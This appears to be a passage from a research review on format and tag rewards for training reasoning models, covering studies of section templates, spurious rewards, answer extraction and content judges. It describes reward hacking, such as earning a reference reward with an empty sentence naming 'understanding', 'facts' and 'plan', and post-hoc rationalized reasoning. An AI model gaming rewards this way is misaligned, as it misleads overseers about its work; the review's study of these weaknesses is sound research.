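The tag reward is 1 if every tag appears exactly once and in order, and 0 otherwise. The reference reward gives one third for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the think section. A derivation that contains the sentence "I will ignore the understanding, the facts and the plan" gets the full reference reward. If the check is an ordinary substring search, as the formula suggests, "plane" in a geometry solution also counts as "plan".

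The confidence reward is harder to earn with empty text. Let *p* be the confidence score divided by 10, and let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 − (*p* − *c*)², with a penalty for leaving out the score. A confidence of 8 earns 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. The reward does not depend on the content of the audit that comes with the score.

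With equal weights, a model can get most of the reward without solving the problem. A wrong answer with all the tags, all three words and a confidence of 0 earns 0.75, the same as a right answer with all the tags, none of the three words and a confidence of 10.

### References rose and adherence stayed the same

After GRPO, more than 99.7% of outputs on average had all six sections in the right order. Sun and colleagues don't give the rate after fine-tuning alone. If it was already close to 100%, the tag reward was saturated from the start of GRPO.

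References to the earlier sections changed the most. After fine-tuning, between 7% and 66% of derivations cited a given section by its tag, depending on the section, the model and the benchmark. After GRPO, between 82% and 100% did.

The researchers measured adherence by asking another model, QwQ-32B, whether each derivation kept to the stated understanding, used only the listed facts, and followed the plan exactly. The table compares the two measures for the 8-billion-parameter model's plan section. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

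| Benchmark | Cites the plan, before GRPO | Cites the plan, after | Follows the plan, before GRPO | Follows the plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.4% | 91.8% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.7% | 88.7% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 53.6% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 50.4% | 99.6% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The model cited its plan about twice as often after GRPO but followed it about as often as before. The other sections and model sizes show the same pattern. Of the 36 adherence scores, 7 rose during GRPO, 12 fell and 17 did not change. All were between 0.89 and 1.00.

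The models seem to have written few empty references, although these would also have earned the reference reward. Sun and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus each paragraph that cited an earlier section, along with that section, and it judged that between 91.8% and 98.0% of the references drew on the cited content. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned models already wrote references of this kind, and GRPO made them more frequent. Also, a single mention of each word earns the full reward, so further mentions in the derivation would not increase it.

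### How strict were the judges?

The adherence scores seem almost too high, given that QwQ-32B was instructed to fail any derivation that reordered, skipped or added a step. Between 9.8% and 13.6% of the paragraphs in these derivations open with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", which Sun and colleagues count as reflection. Rechecking work or trying another approach adds steps, so QwQ-32B probably passed many outputs that a literal reading of the instructions would fail.

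Claude Opus gave even higher scores, between 0.96 and 1.00. Human raters were somewhat stricter. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the 8-billion-parameter model on 20 problems from each benchmark, with three workers per problem. They rated adherence to the plan at 0.92 on MATH500 and GSM8K and 0.83 on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The workers found more departures from the plan on the harder problems, though most derivations still followed it.

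These ratings have no control showing how the judges would score a mismatched plan and derivation. The researchers could have paired some derivations with a plan for a different method, such as a derivation that counts packs of pens under a plan to find the price of one pen. If the judges had passed many of those pairs, a score of 0.9 would mean little. The human raters saw only outputs produced after GRPO, so their ratings can't show whether GRPO changed anything.

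### Does the facts section reveal what the model used?

Sun and colleagues also tested behavior that no reward had scored. They added a sentence to each question giving the correct answer and attributing it to an authoritative professor. They then counted how often the output mentioned this hint in cases where the model was wrong without it and right with it. For comparison, they trained a "Plain" model of each size on the same number of examples, which contained only a think section and an answer, and ran GRPO with only the correctness reward.

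At 8 billion parameters, the model with six sections mentioned the hint in 95.7% of such cases on AIME, compared with 66.0% for the plain model. On MATH500 the figures were 93.4% and 78.3%, and on GPQA-Diamond 85.6% and 81.7%. The researchers partly credit the facts section, where the model lists everything it has been told before solving the problem.

That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the section would help readers see where an answer came from. It also suggests that fine-tuning was the cause, because the examples taught the models to list the information stated in the problem, and the hint was part of the problem. But the researchers did not run the hint test on the models that had only been fine-tuned.

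### Changing the numbers

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depend on the content of the understanding, facts and plan sections, and not only whether the model follows the format. They took outputs with right answers, multiplied every number in those sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the model rewrite everything from the think section onward. In the earlier example, "12 pens" in the facts section might become "36 pens", while the number in the question would still be 12. A model that takes its numbers from the facts section would then get the price wrong.

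Each cell below shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from 100%. The number in parentheses is the share of questions the model normally gets wrong on that benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.5 (70.7) | 50.0 (74.6) | 26.7 (16.2) | 37.3 (15.9) |
| 4B | 36.8 (43.0) | 21.3 (59.4) | 9.0 (7.6) | 22.0 (9.2) |
| 8B | 18.8 (33.0) | 13.5 (46.0) | 4.4 (4.7) | 9.5 (5.3) |

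The numbers in parentheses matter because accuracy could fall even if nobody changed the sections. A model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes fail when it tries again, and the researchers don't report a control in which the model rewrote its derivation from the original sections. If the models sample their outputs, as the variation across the ten test runs suggests, this effect is limited. A model should fail no more often when it retries problems it has just solved than it does overall, because those problems are, on average, easier for it than the rest.

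In five of the twelve cells, the drop is larger than this ceiling, so the altered numbers must have caused at least part of it. The clearest case is the smallest model on GSM8K, where the altered numbers account for at least 21 of the 37 points. The largest drop in the table, 50 points on GPQA-Diamond, is much weaker evidence because the smallest model gets about 25% of these four-option questions right, the rate expected from guessing. Many of the answers that qualified for the test were therefore probably lucky. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only the GSM8K drop exceeds the ceiling, by about four points.

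The drops get smaller as the models get larger. One possible explanation is that larger models use the sections but are better at recovering from errors in them. Sun and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and found that the larger models first used the altered numbers, then reread the question and corrected the mismatch. This supports the explanation if those outputs are typical. The fine-tuning examples would have encouraged such corrections, since the prompt for the derivation had asked for them.

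The other explanation is that larger models work mostly from the question and treat the facts section as a copy they don't need. Counting the outputs that calculate with 36 pens before returning to 12 would help decide between the two explanations, because those outputs have clearly used the facts section. Outputs that write 12 from the start probably have not. The researchers don't report either count. Under both explanations, changing the facts seldom changed the larger model's answer. If the trend continued to much larger models, which nobody has tested with this template, the early sections would hardly affect the answer.

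The number test started only from right answers, so it can't show whether the sections also drive the model's mistakes. This makes its scope narrower than causal use in general. *RFEval*, a benchmark of 7,186 cases, defines faithful reasoning in a way that applies whether or not the answer is right. The reasoning must take a coherent stance that leads to the answer, and it must also cause the answer.

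Changing the numbers also tests the facts much more than the plan. The fine-tuning examples had plans without calculations, so a typical plan contains few numbers to alter. A plan to count the packs and multiply by the price of a pack, for example, stays the same after the change. The researchers did not try the cleaner experiment of swapping in an equally good plan for a different method.

### Does the self-assessment depend on the derivation?

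Sun and colleagues tested the last section, the self-assessment, in a similar way. They replaced words and numbers throughout the reasoning with random ones, kept the final answer, and had the model write a new self-assessment. Average confidence fell on every benchmark at every model size, so the reasoning text influenced the confidence score.

The effect was usually small. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model's confidence fell from 9.75 to 9.48 out of 10. On AIME, the smallest model's confidence fell from 6.69 to 5.22, while the largest model's fell from 8.62 to 8.17. The researchers conclude that the model actively evaluates its own reasoning, but the quarter-point drop on MATH500 is weak support for that. They don't state what share of the words they replaced, so the response might have been weak partly because they replaced only a few.

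The confidence scores are still informative about the answers. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was on average within about three percentage points of its stated confidence. A model could achieve this by judging how hard the question looks, without checking the derivation. The reward compares the score only with the outcome, so it can't distinguish a model that does this from one that checks its derivation.

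### What did GRPO contribute?

Sun and colleagues also trained two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward removed, one without the reference reward and one without the confidence reward. They did not train one without the tag reward. These versions were mostly less accurate than the full one, by up to about three points, and the researchers conclude that the rewards work best together.

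The differences are too small to support that conclusion. When the researchers trained the full version three more times with identical settings, its accuracy on GSM8K was 74.5%, 79.8% and 83.0%. The version without the reference reward scored 81.5%, which is within that range. The readability percentages for the reduced versions should add up to 100, but they come to 106 in one case and 93 in the other. The researchers also don't report how often the reduced versions cited their earlier sections or followed their plans.

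Most of the substantive structure in these outputs therefore comes from fine-tuning. Before any reward applied, the models already wrote plans and followed them in their derivations. GRPO increased the number of explicit references, and the reference reward is the obvious cause, since the correctness reward doesn't directly favor the word "facts". References help a reader trace each step to its source, but the derivations relied on the earlier sections about as often without them.

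The format rewards may also have kept the sections in place while the model trained for right answers, an effect the experiments could not detect. Models may need such rewards to keep the sections. When Sanyal and colleagues made the think section optional, their models dropped it, and when Kou and colleagues trained only for right answers, a habit they had planted through fine-tuning disappeared within 400 steps. Researchers could test this by running GRPO on the fine-tuned six-section model with only the correctness reward. If adherence stayed near 0.95, fine-tuning would be enough. If the plans shrank or the derivations followed them less closely, we could credit the format rewards with preserving the reasoning. The plain models can't be used for this test because they never learned the sections.

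Training was also short. One pass through 2,000 problems with four outputs each gives 8,000 outputs, which may be too few for evasions to spread. Gan and colleagues found that hidden thinking took several hundred steps to spread, and a model might need about as long to learn to name the three words without using the sections.

One reason the sections could erode is that they seem to lower accuracy on hard problems. The researchers compared the six-section and plain models on AIME 2025 and two years of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The six-section models scored lower in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 56.7% with the sections and 68.3% without them.

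Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to the rewards, which train the model partly for goals other than correct answers. Correctness made up only a quarter of the total reward. The layout itself could also hurt, because it makes the model commit to a plan before exploring the problem. If so, longer training for correct answers would tend to push the model away from using the sections on the problems where they do the most harm, and the format rewards would have to counteract this.

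The main results extend beyond Qwen models. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained in the same way, QwQ-32B scored its derivations between 0.89 and 1.00 for adherence. The Llama model's accuracy was one to five points lower than the matching plain model's.

### Functional tags for reasoning written after the answer

Tags can also help before training, when developers generate reasoning for fine-tuning. Developers often have questions with good answers but no written reasoning. They can give a model the question and answer and ask for reasoning that leads from one to the other, as Wang and colleagues did for TON. The risk is that the model writes a justification for an answer it already knows, but a student model that imitates this text has to reason without seeing the answer.

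Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, reduce this risk by having the model write a skeleton first. Each line of the skeleton has one of eight functional tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtrack, reflection or branch) and a short description of the step without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton, with the answer still visible. The method uses no format reward, so it tests how functional tags affect the content of reasoning, not how reinforcement learning affects the use of tags.

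The researchers measure dependence on the answer, which they call anchoring, at three levels:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the reasoning, leaving out words that were already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average reduction in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's improbability that the reasoning removes. If the average log-probability of the answer's tokens is −2.0 bits without the reasoning and −1.8 bits with it, the score is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1.

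The third measure has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues used to assess reliance on images. A low value isn't always good, because sound reasoning should make its conclusion easier to predict. Peng and colleagues therefore also had a model check whether the reasoning still aimed at the same kind of response as the reference answer. The reasoning did so in 98.9% of cases with the skeleton and 99.6% with an ordinary prompt.

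They rescaled the three scores so that 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is the median of the methods they compared.

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, answer visible | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words but made each next token depend more on the answer. A check for leaked words would have shown an improvement. The skeleton lowered all three scores, although the rescaling exaggerates the changes. On the original scale, the reasoning reduced the answer's improbability by 5.8% with the ordinary prompt and by 4.6% with the skeleton.

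The skeleton also had a small effect in a direct test. Peng and colleagues kept the question, swapped the visible answer for another, and had the model write the reasoning again. On a scale where 1 means the old and new reasoning share no content words, the difference was 0.903 with the ordinary prompt and 0.856 with the skeleton, so the reasoning still changed almost completely with the answer. The researchers call the method a mitigation and say it doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

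They had dropped an earlier measure, meant to detect rationalization from how uncertainty rises and falls along the text. It turned out to depend heavily on the length of the reasoning and to be sensitive to its formatting. Short, smooth, template-like text could score well while still encoding the answer. Any automatic score of tagged reasoning has the same risk, because the tags themselves can change the score.

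To see which parts of the skeleton mattered, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning from each reduced version of the method. They tested each fine-tuned model on GPQA-Diamond and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests for which another model grades the answers.

| Training reasoning | ArenaHard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Full skeleton method, with a fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 56.6 |
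| Without the functional tags | 55.8 | 54.2 |
| Without the step descriptions | 53.4 | 52.8 |
| Skeleton lines mixed into the reasoning, not written first | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary prompt | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Removing the tags lowered the student model's scores the least. The descriptions of the steps mattered more, and writing the whole skeleton before the reasoning mattered most. The scores don't measure anchoring, so they don't show which part reduces rationalization. They do fit the results from Sun and colleagues, whose fine-tuning examples also put a written plan before each derivation.

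Peng and colleagues also tried to enforce the structure more strictly. Instead of describing the skeleton in the prompt, they made the model fill in typed fields for each step, which a program checked and converted into the final layout. This removed many formatting errors and lowered lexical anchoring from 35.6 to 26.5, but trajectory anchoring rose from 31.7 to 36.5 and probabilistic anchoring from 37.0 to 40.0. The share of paragraphs with only one sentence also rose, from 2.3% under the natural-language prompt to 54.2%, because the model tended to justify each field separately instead of building one continuous argument. The researchers kept the natural-language prompt because they did not want the student model to learn that style.

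## Does higher accuracy show that reasoning was preserved?

Several of the experiments so far used accuracy as indirect evidence that a model still reasons inside its template. This evidence is weak because rewards that don't depend on whether the answer is right can also raise accuracy.

### Rewarding format and length without right answers

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six models with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Their format reward was 1 if the output contained a boxed answer that a program could parse as mathematics, and 0 otherwise. It did not check for think tags or sections. A wrong number in a box scored 1, while an empty box or a malformed expression such as "x +* 2" scored 0.

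They added a second reward for length. If *x* is the length of the output as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

1 − (1 − 2*x*)² when *x* is at most 0.5, and 1 − 2(2*x* − 1)² when it is higher

An output that is a quarter of the maximum length earns 0.75, one that is half the maximum earns 1, and one that reaches the maximum earns −1. Without a valid box, the total can't be positive.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on MATH500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

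| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

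The models learned the format first. Over 85% of the improvement came in about the first 15 steps, when the format-only run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the run that rewarded right answers. The format-only run then leveled off. Outputs got shorter for the first 30 steps under all three rewards. With the length reward, they then grew until step 100, and accuracy also rose.

Xin and colleagues report that rewarding format and length together reaches more than 90% of the performance of training on right answers. That ratio compares final scores, which include what the models could already do before training. The 72-billion-parameter model improved by 6.5 points with format and length rewards and by 8.3 points with training on right answers, so format and length produced 78% of the improvement. The format reward alone produced about 91% of the improvement for the 7-billion-parameter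 Qwen model, but only 44% for Mathstral.

Much of the accuracy gain from format-only training may come from the grader being able to read more answers. Among MATH500 solutions sampled from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 87.3% had a valid format before training and 96.3% after format-only training. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. If every right answer was in a valid format, the share of validly formatted answers that were right rose only from 70.7% to 72.8%. Training on right answers raised that share to 77.9%.

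*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* points the same way.

 

In that 2025 paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model boxed its answers about equally often whether it was rewarded only for format or for correct answers, but it scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500 when rewarded for correct answers. Boxing accounts for part of the improvement, and rewarding correct answers adds something else.

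Xin and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out skills the models already had. Given 64 attempts at each MATH500 problem, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.0% of them at least once, the same as after format-only training. But a score that high leaves little room for a new skill to raise it, and with 64 attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

### Gains that appear on one family of models

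In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any output that contained a non-empty box. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised accuracy by 21.4 points, more than the format reward did, so learning to use the box can't be the only source of these gains.

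The format reward also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly stayed flat or got worse. Xin and colleagues did find gains on Llama and Mistral models, but their Llama model had gone through an additional stage of pretraining and their Mistral model, Mathstral, is a mathematics model, so both may have had more skill for training to bring out.

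For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such skill is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even under rewards unrelated to correctness. Raising that share to 100% and changing nothing else would add about 11.5 points to accuracy (0.35 × 32.9), so roughly ten of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards would remain unexplained.

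In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information. When Xin and colleagues turned clipping off, their format-and-length run still reached 55.0%, so their gains don't depend on clipping.

A more troubling explanation for higher accuracy is that the model memorized the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, accuracy would rise while the reasoning got worse.

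Results on newer problems are mixed. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the one for right answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Xin and colleagues report that format-only training raised the score from 3.3% to 16.7%, the same score that training on right answers reached. The set has 30 problems, so this is an increase from one solved problem to five.

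The starting score is also disputed. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500 before training, not 49.4%. The format-trained model's 63.2% would then be no improvement, although that model might also score higher under the critics' setup. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers report that one odd prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, more than the 13.8 points gained by training with the format reward.

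### Reading the same answers twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported accuracy gain comes from the program that extracts the answers. The study centers on seven pairs of models (five with 7 billion parameters, two with 1.5 billion), each made up of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the same letter in a box. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers counted the trained model's answer as right and the base model's as wrong.

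Lyu scored the same saved outputs with extractors copied from public code and with a more tolerant one that also accepts answers stated in the text. The main result covers four of the 7-billion-parameter pairs on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. It includes only comparisons that showed a clear gain under a public extractor and in which the tolerant one could extract enough of both models' answers. The average gain in these comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the tolerant one, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. When language models read the responses in place of the tolerant extractor, the share was 77%.

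The problem was much smaller in free-form mathematics. On MATH-500 and the arithmetic set GSM8K, both models in a pair boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that could be read, and the extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost the same gain as the tolerant one. Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for, so the 82% is not a correction to published scores.

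### Does a required format cost accuracy?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that restricting a model's output format lowers its accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter restrictions generally lower it more. Later results suggest that the effect depends on the model and on whether it was trained with the format. Sun and colleagues' six-section template lowered accuracy on hard competition problems, while Sanyal and colleagues' strict think-then-answer reward usually beat the looser one.

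In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models and report that rigid format requirements can hurt the weaker ones. *CoRE* (2026) reports that without an instruction to box the answer, models outside the Qwen-Math family start out boxing poorly and scoring near zero.

Rewarding only boxed answers can slow training. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems and boxes 10% of its answers, whether or not they are correct. If only correct, boxed answers earn the accuracy reward, 3% of its outputs earn it. A group of eight outputs then has a 22% chance of containing at least one rewarded output, compared with 94% if the grader accepts correct answers with or without a box. Until the model learns to box its answers, most groups give it no information about which reasoning works.

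A template can also hide ability that a model already has. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that a base model's score depends heavily on its prompt template, and that a mismatched template can suppress the model's reasoning until reinforcement learning restores it. The recovered accuracy then looks like new ability gained from training.

### Training one model on many templates

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on several templates at once, using 13 templates for two of the models and 35 for the third. Some templates required think and answer tags, some asked for step-by-step work, and others did not prescribe a layout. Some of the templates in the set of 13 also required a section for checking the solution. Each group of outputs shared one template and its matching format reward, which usually counted tags without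 checking their order.

At their best checkpoints, the models trained on many templates scored 3 to 8 points above plain GRPO, averaged over all test questions, and 1 to 5 points above DAPO. Lu and colleagues chose the checkpoints based on benchmark results, which favors a method that can train longer. Their best checkpoint by one measure came at step 2,720, about 41 passes through the 8,523 training problems if a step is one batch of 128. Their GRPO-type and DAPO baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps.

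When the researchers kept the templates but rewarded only right answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly ignored the requested layouts and wrote free-form reasoning. It was also less accurate and collapsed at about 1,500 steps. The format rewards therefore preserved the layouts and seem to have helped training. Lu and colleagues suggest that averaging over templates keeps the model from overfitting to any one.

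The trained model was about equally accurate under every template the researchers tested, including those with different layouts. This is hard to explain if one layout organizes the reasoning better than another. The researchers compared solutions to one problem under three templates and found them mathematically similar, but they did not measure whether the checking sections caught mistakes. They did not use those templates with the distilled DeepSeek model, because its responses already expressed doubt often and the templates slightly lowered its accuracy.

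A reported gain can also depend heavily on the baseline. In this study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 61.8% on MATH500 before training and gained 13.6 points from GRPO training that rewarded correct answers. In the experiments of Xin and colleagues, the same model started at 32.4% and gained 34.4 points.

### When structure means the order of the steps

One result seems to favor templates directly. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) claim that the structure of reasoning examples matters more than their content. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long chains of thought, then repeated the training with altered examples. Training on examples with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones, and removing reasoning keywords also had little effect. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered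 accuracy significantly.

"Structure" here means the logical order of the steps, not tags or headings. In a solution to the question about 12 pens, the line "4 × 2 = 8" depends on the earlier line "12 / 3 = 4". Swapping the lines breaks that dependence, but the output keeps all its tags and would still earn a full format reward. Li and colleagues' result supports preserving this logical order. However, they studied supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show what a model would learn from a format reward.

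### Controls that would separate the explanations

A higher score after format training could have at least four causes, and each calls for its own control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader finds more answers | Rescore the saved outputs with an extractor that accepts an answer anywhere | Most of the gain disappears |
| The model uses skills it already had | Give the untrained model its best prompt, and train another copy with random rewards | Either one matches most of the gain |
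| Outputs are longer | Train with the same length reward but without the template | The gain is about the same |
| The reasoning is better organized | Keep the number of tags and the length, but replace names such as "facts" and "plan" with "part A" and "part B" | The gain shrinks |

The test with meaningless names comes closest to showing whether a template helps the reasoning, but none of the studies above ran it. Both arms should include an outcome reward, because a format-only reward gives the model no reason to use the sections well. The test also needs repeated runs, models outside the Qwen family, and problems newer than the models' training data. The model could still write a plan in "part A" out of habit, so researchers would have to read the sections as well as compare the scores.

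## What must be added to a format check to hold the content?

A string match gives an empty plan and a useful plan the same score, so something else in training has to reward the useful one more. Developers have tried setting up the task so that a later step needs what the section contains, or having a judge score the content.

### Making the next step depend on the section

In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to solve hard problems in several rounds. In each round the model writes a think section, followed by a summary in separate tags if it hasn't finished. A program extracts the summary and builds the next prompt from only the original question and that summary, so the model no longer sees anything else it wrote. The loop ends when the model gives a conclusion instead of a summary, when the program finds no valid summary, or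 after a maximum number of rounds (five in training).

Suppose the model finds in the first round that *x* must be even and that an obvious substitution doesn't help. If the summary records both facts, the second round starts from them, but if it contains only "I made good progress", the second round has only the question to work with.

The basic reward is 1 if the last output contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Every round in the sequence gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a good first summary when it leads to a right answer three rounds later. The reward has no format term, but if the model breaks the summary tags before it has an answer, the loop stops and the output gets 0. Breaking the tags after reaching the right answer does not lower the reward.

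A model that wrote an empty summary would presumably also lose its reward, but only on problems it couldn't solve in one round. Rounds in training could run to 10,240 tokens, which is plenty for an easy question. The model would still solve such a question after starting again from nothing, and training would reinforce the useless summary along with the right answer.

Yan and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to teach the layout and reinforcement learning to teach the model when to summarize, what to keep and how to continue. They write that this kind of reasoning is effective because of good decisions in each round, "not the format itself." This is also the best argument in their work against a separate format reward, since once the model knows the layout, the task already penalizes the formatting errors that matter.

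To make the fine-tuning examples, the researchers cut existing chains of thought into segments of up to 6,000 tokens. Another model summarized each segment in at most 1,000 tokens. It could read only that segment and the previous summary, because the trained model would have only those to work from. Summaries written with more context might have taught the trained model to invent details.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

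| Model and method | AIME 2024, before RL | AIME 2024, after RL | Average, before RL | Average, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one long chain of thought | 26.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| 1.5B, rounds with summaries | 29.5 | 50.9 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| 4B, one long chain of thought | 44.1 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 |
| 4B, rounds with summaries | 43.7 | 52.3 | 53.7 | 58.7 |

The smaller model gained much more from the rounds than the larger one. Some of the gain may come from a larger token limit. In the tests, the ordinary models could write up to 32,000 tokens, while the models with summaries had up to ten rounds of 8,000 tokens each. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 20,000 tokens per problem with summaries and 14,500 without them.

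### Did the summaries improve?

Yan and colleagues tested the content of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's summaries by replacing them while it was solving a problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had written the summaries for fine-tuning, also wrote the replacements.

| Benchmark | Before RL: own summaries | Before RL: replaced | After RL: own summaries | After RL: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 48.4 |
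| AIME 2025 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 35.8 | 33.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model did better with the other model's summaries than with its own, but afterwards it did better with its own. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly taught the model the procedure, and that reinforcement learning then taught it to write summaries that help. If so, rewarding right answers improved the content of a required section, even though no reward scored that section.

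Each AIME score comes from 30 problems with 32 attempts each, so the sampling error of a difference can reach about two points. No single row is strong evidence, but all three changed direction in the same way. The trained model may also have adapted to its own style of summary, so that a different style disrupts it even when the content is just as good. This swap compares two reasonable summaries, while replacing the summary with a false or empty one would test whether the model needs the content.

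In a related experiment, the researchers gave the trained model's summaries to the original 1.5-billion-parameter model and let it finish the problems in the ordinary way. It did noticeably worse than the trained model. The trained model may be better at using summaries, as the researchers conclude, but the original model was also weaker at these problems to begin with.

A second version of the reward favors finishing early. If *n* is the number of rounds, a right answer earns

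1 − ((*n* − 1) / 5)²

A right answer earns a reward of 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. If two more rounds raised the chance of a right answer from 60% to 70%, the average reward would still fall from 0.60 to 0.59, so training would favor stopping after the first round without writing a summary. In the experiment, this reward cut the smaller model's average output from 20,000 tokens to 10,700 and its average accuracy from 54.0% to 50.6%. Adding a dependent step therefore preserves content only if the model has a reason to take that step.

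### Answering from the description alone

A stricter design also removes the original input. Visionary-R1 and Vision-SR1 train vision-language models this way, so a reader has to answer from a written description of the image without access to the image. Markovian training applies the idea to text, where the answer has to come from the chain of thought without the question.

Suppose the question about 12 pens comes with a photograph of a price sign. The description "The image shows a sign in a shop" has the right tags and is true, but the reader can't work out the price from it. "The sign offers three pens for 2 dollars" gives the reader enough information. A reward for the reader's correct answer would therefore favor the second description, while a format check would score both equally.

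The description can also contain the answer, which weakens this kind of reward. If the model writes "The total is 8 dollars" in the description, the reader can copy it and earn the reward, even if the model guessed. A program could delete the final number before passing the description on, but the model could still state it indirectly, for example as "two times four". The reward therefore shows that the description contains enough information to produce the answer, but not that it contains the observations it should or that the model used them.

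The choice of reader also matters. If the reader is the model being trained, the writer and reader can drift toward wording that works for them but that a person can't follow. A separate reader with fixed weights limits this, because the description has to make sense to a model that isn't learning along with the writer.

### A judge for the reasoning

A content check can score a section of the output directly. In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to write three parts and scored each one: a decision about whether the question needs reasoning, the reasoning, and a boxed answer.

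- The judgement score is 1 if the decision matches a label for the question's difficulty, and 0 otherwise.
- The thinking score is the average of three yes-or-no checks by Google's Gemini. It checks whether the logic is sound, whether the claims agree with the image, the question and general knowledge, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.
- The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

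The total reward is

*R* = 0.9 × (judgement × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

The three scores are multiplied, so a zero in any of them removes the whole 0.9. The table compares this with averaging the scores, which the researchers also tried. All the examples are for a hard question that needs reasoning.

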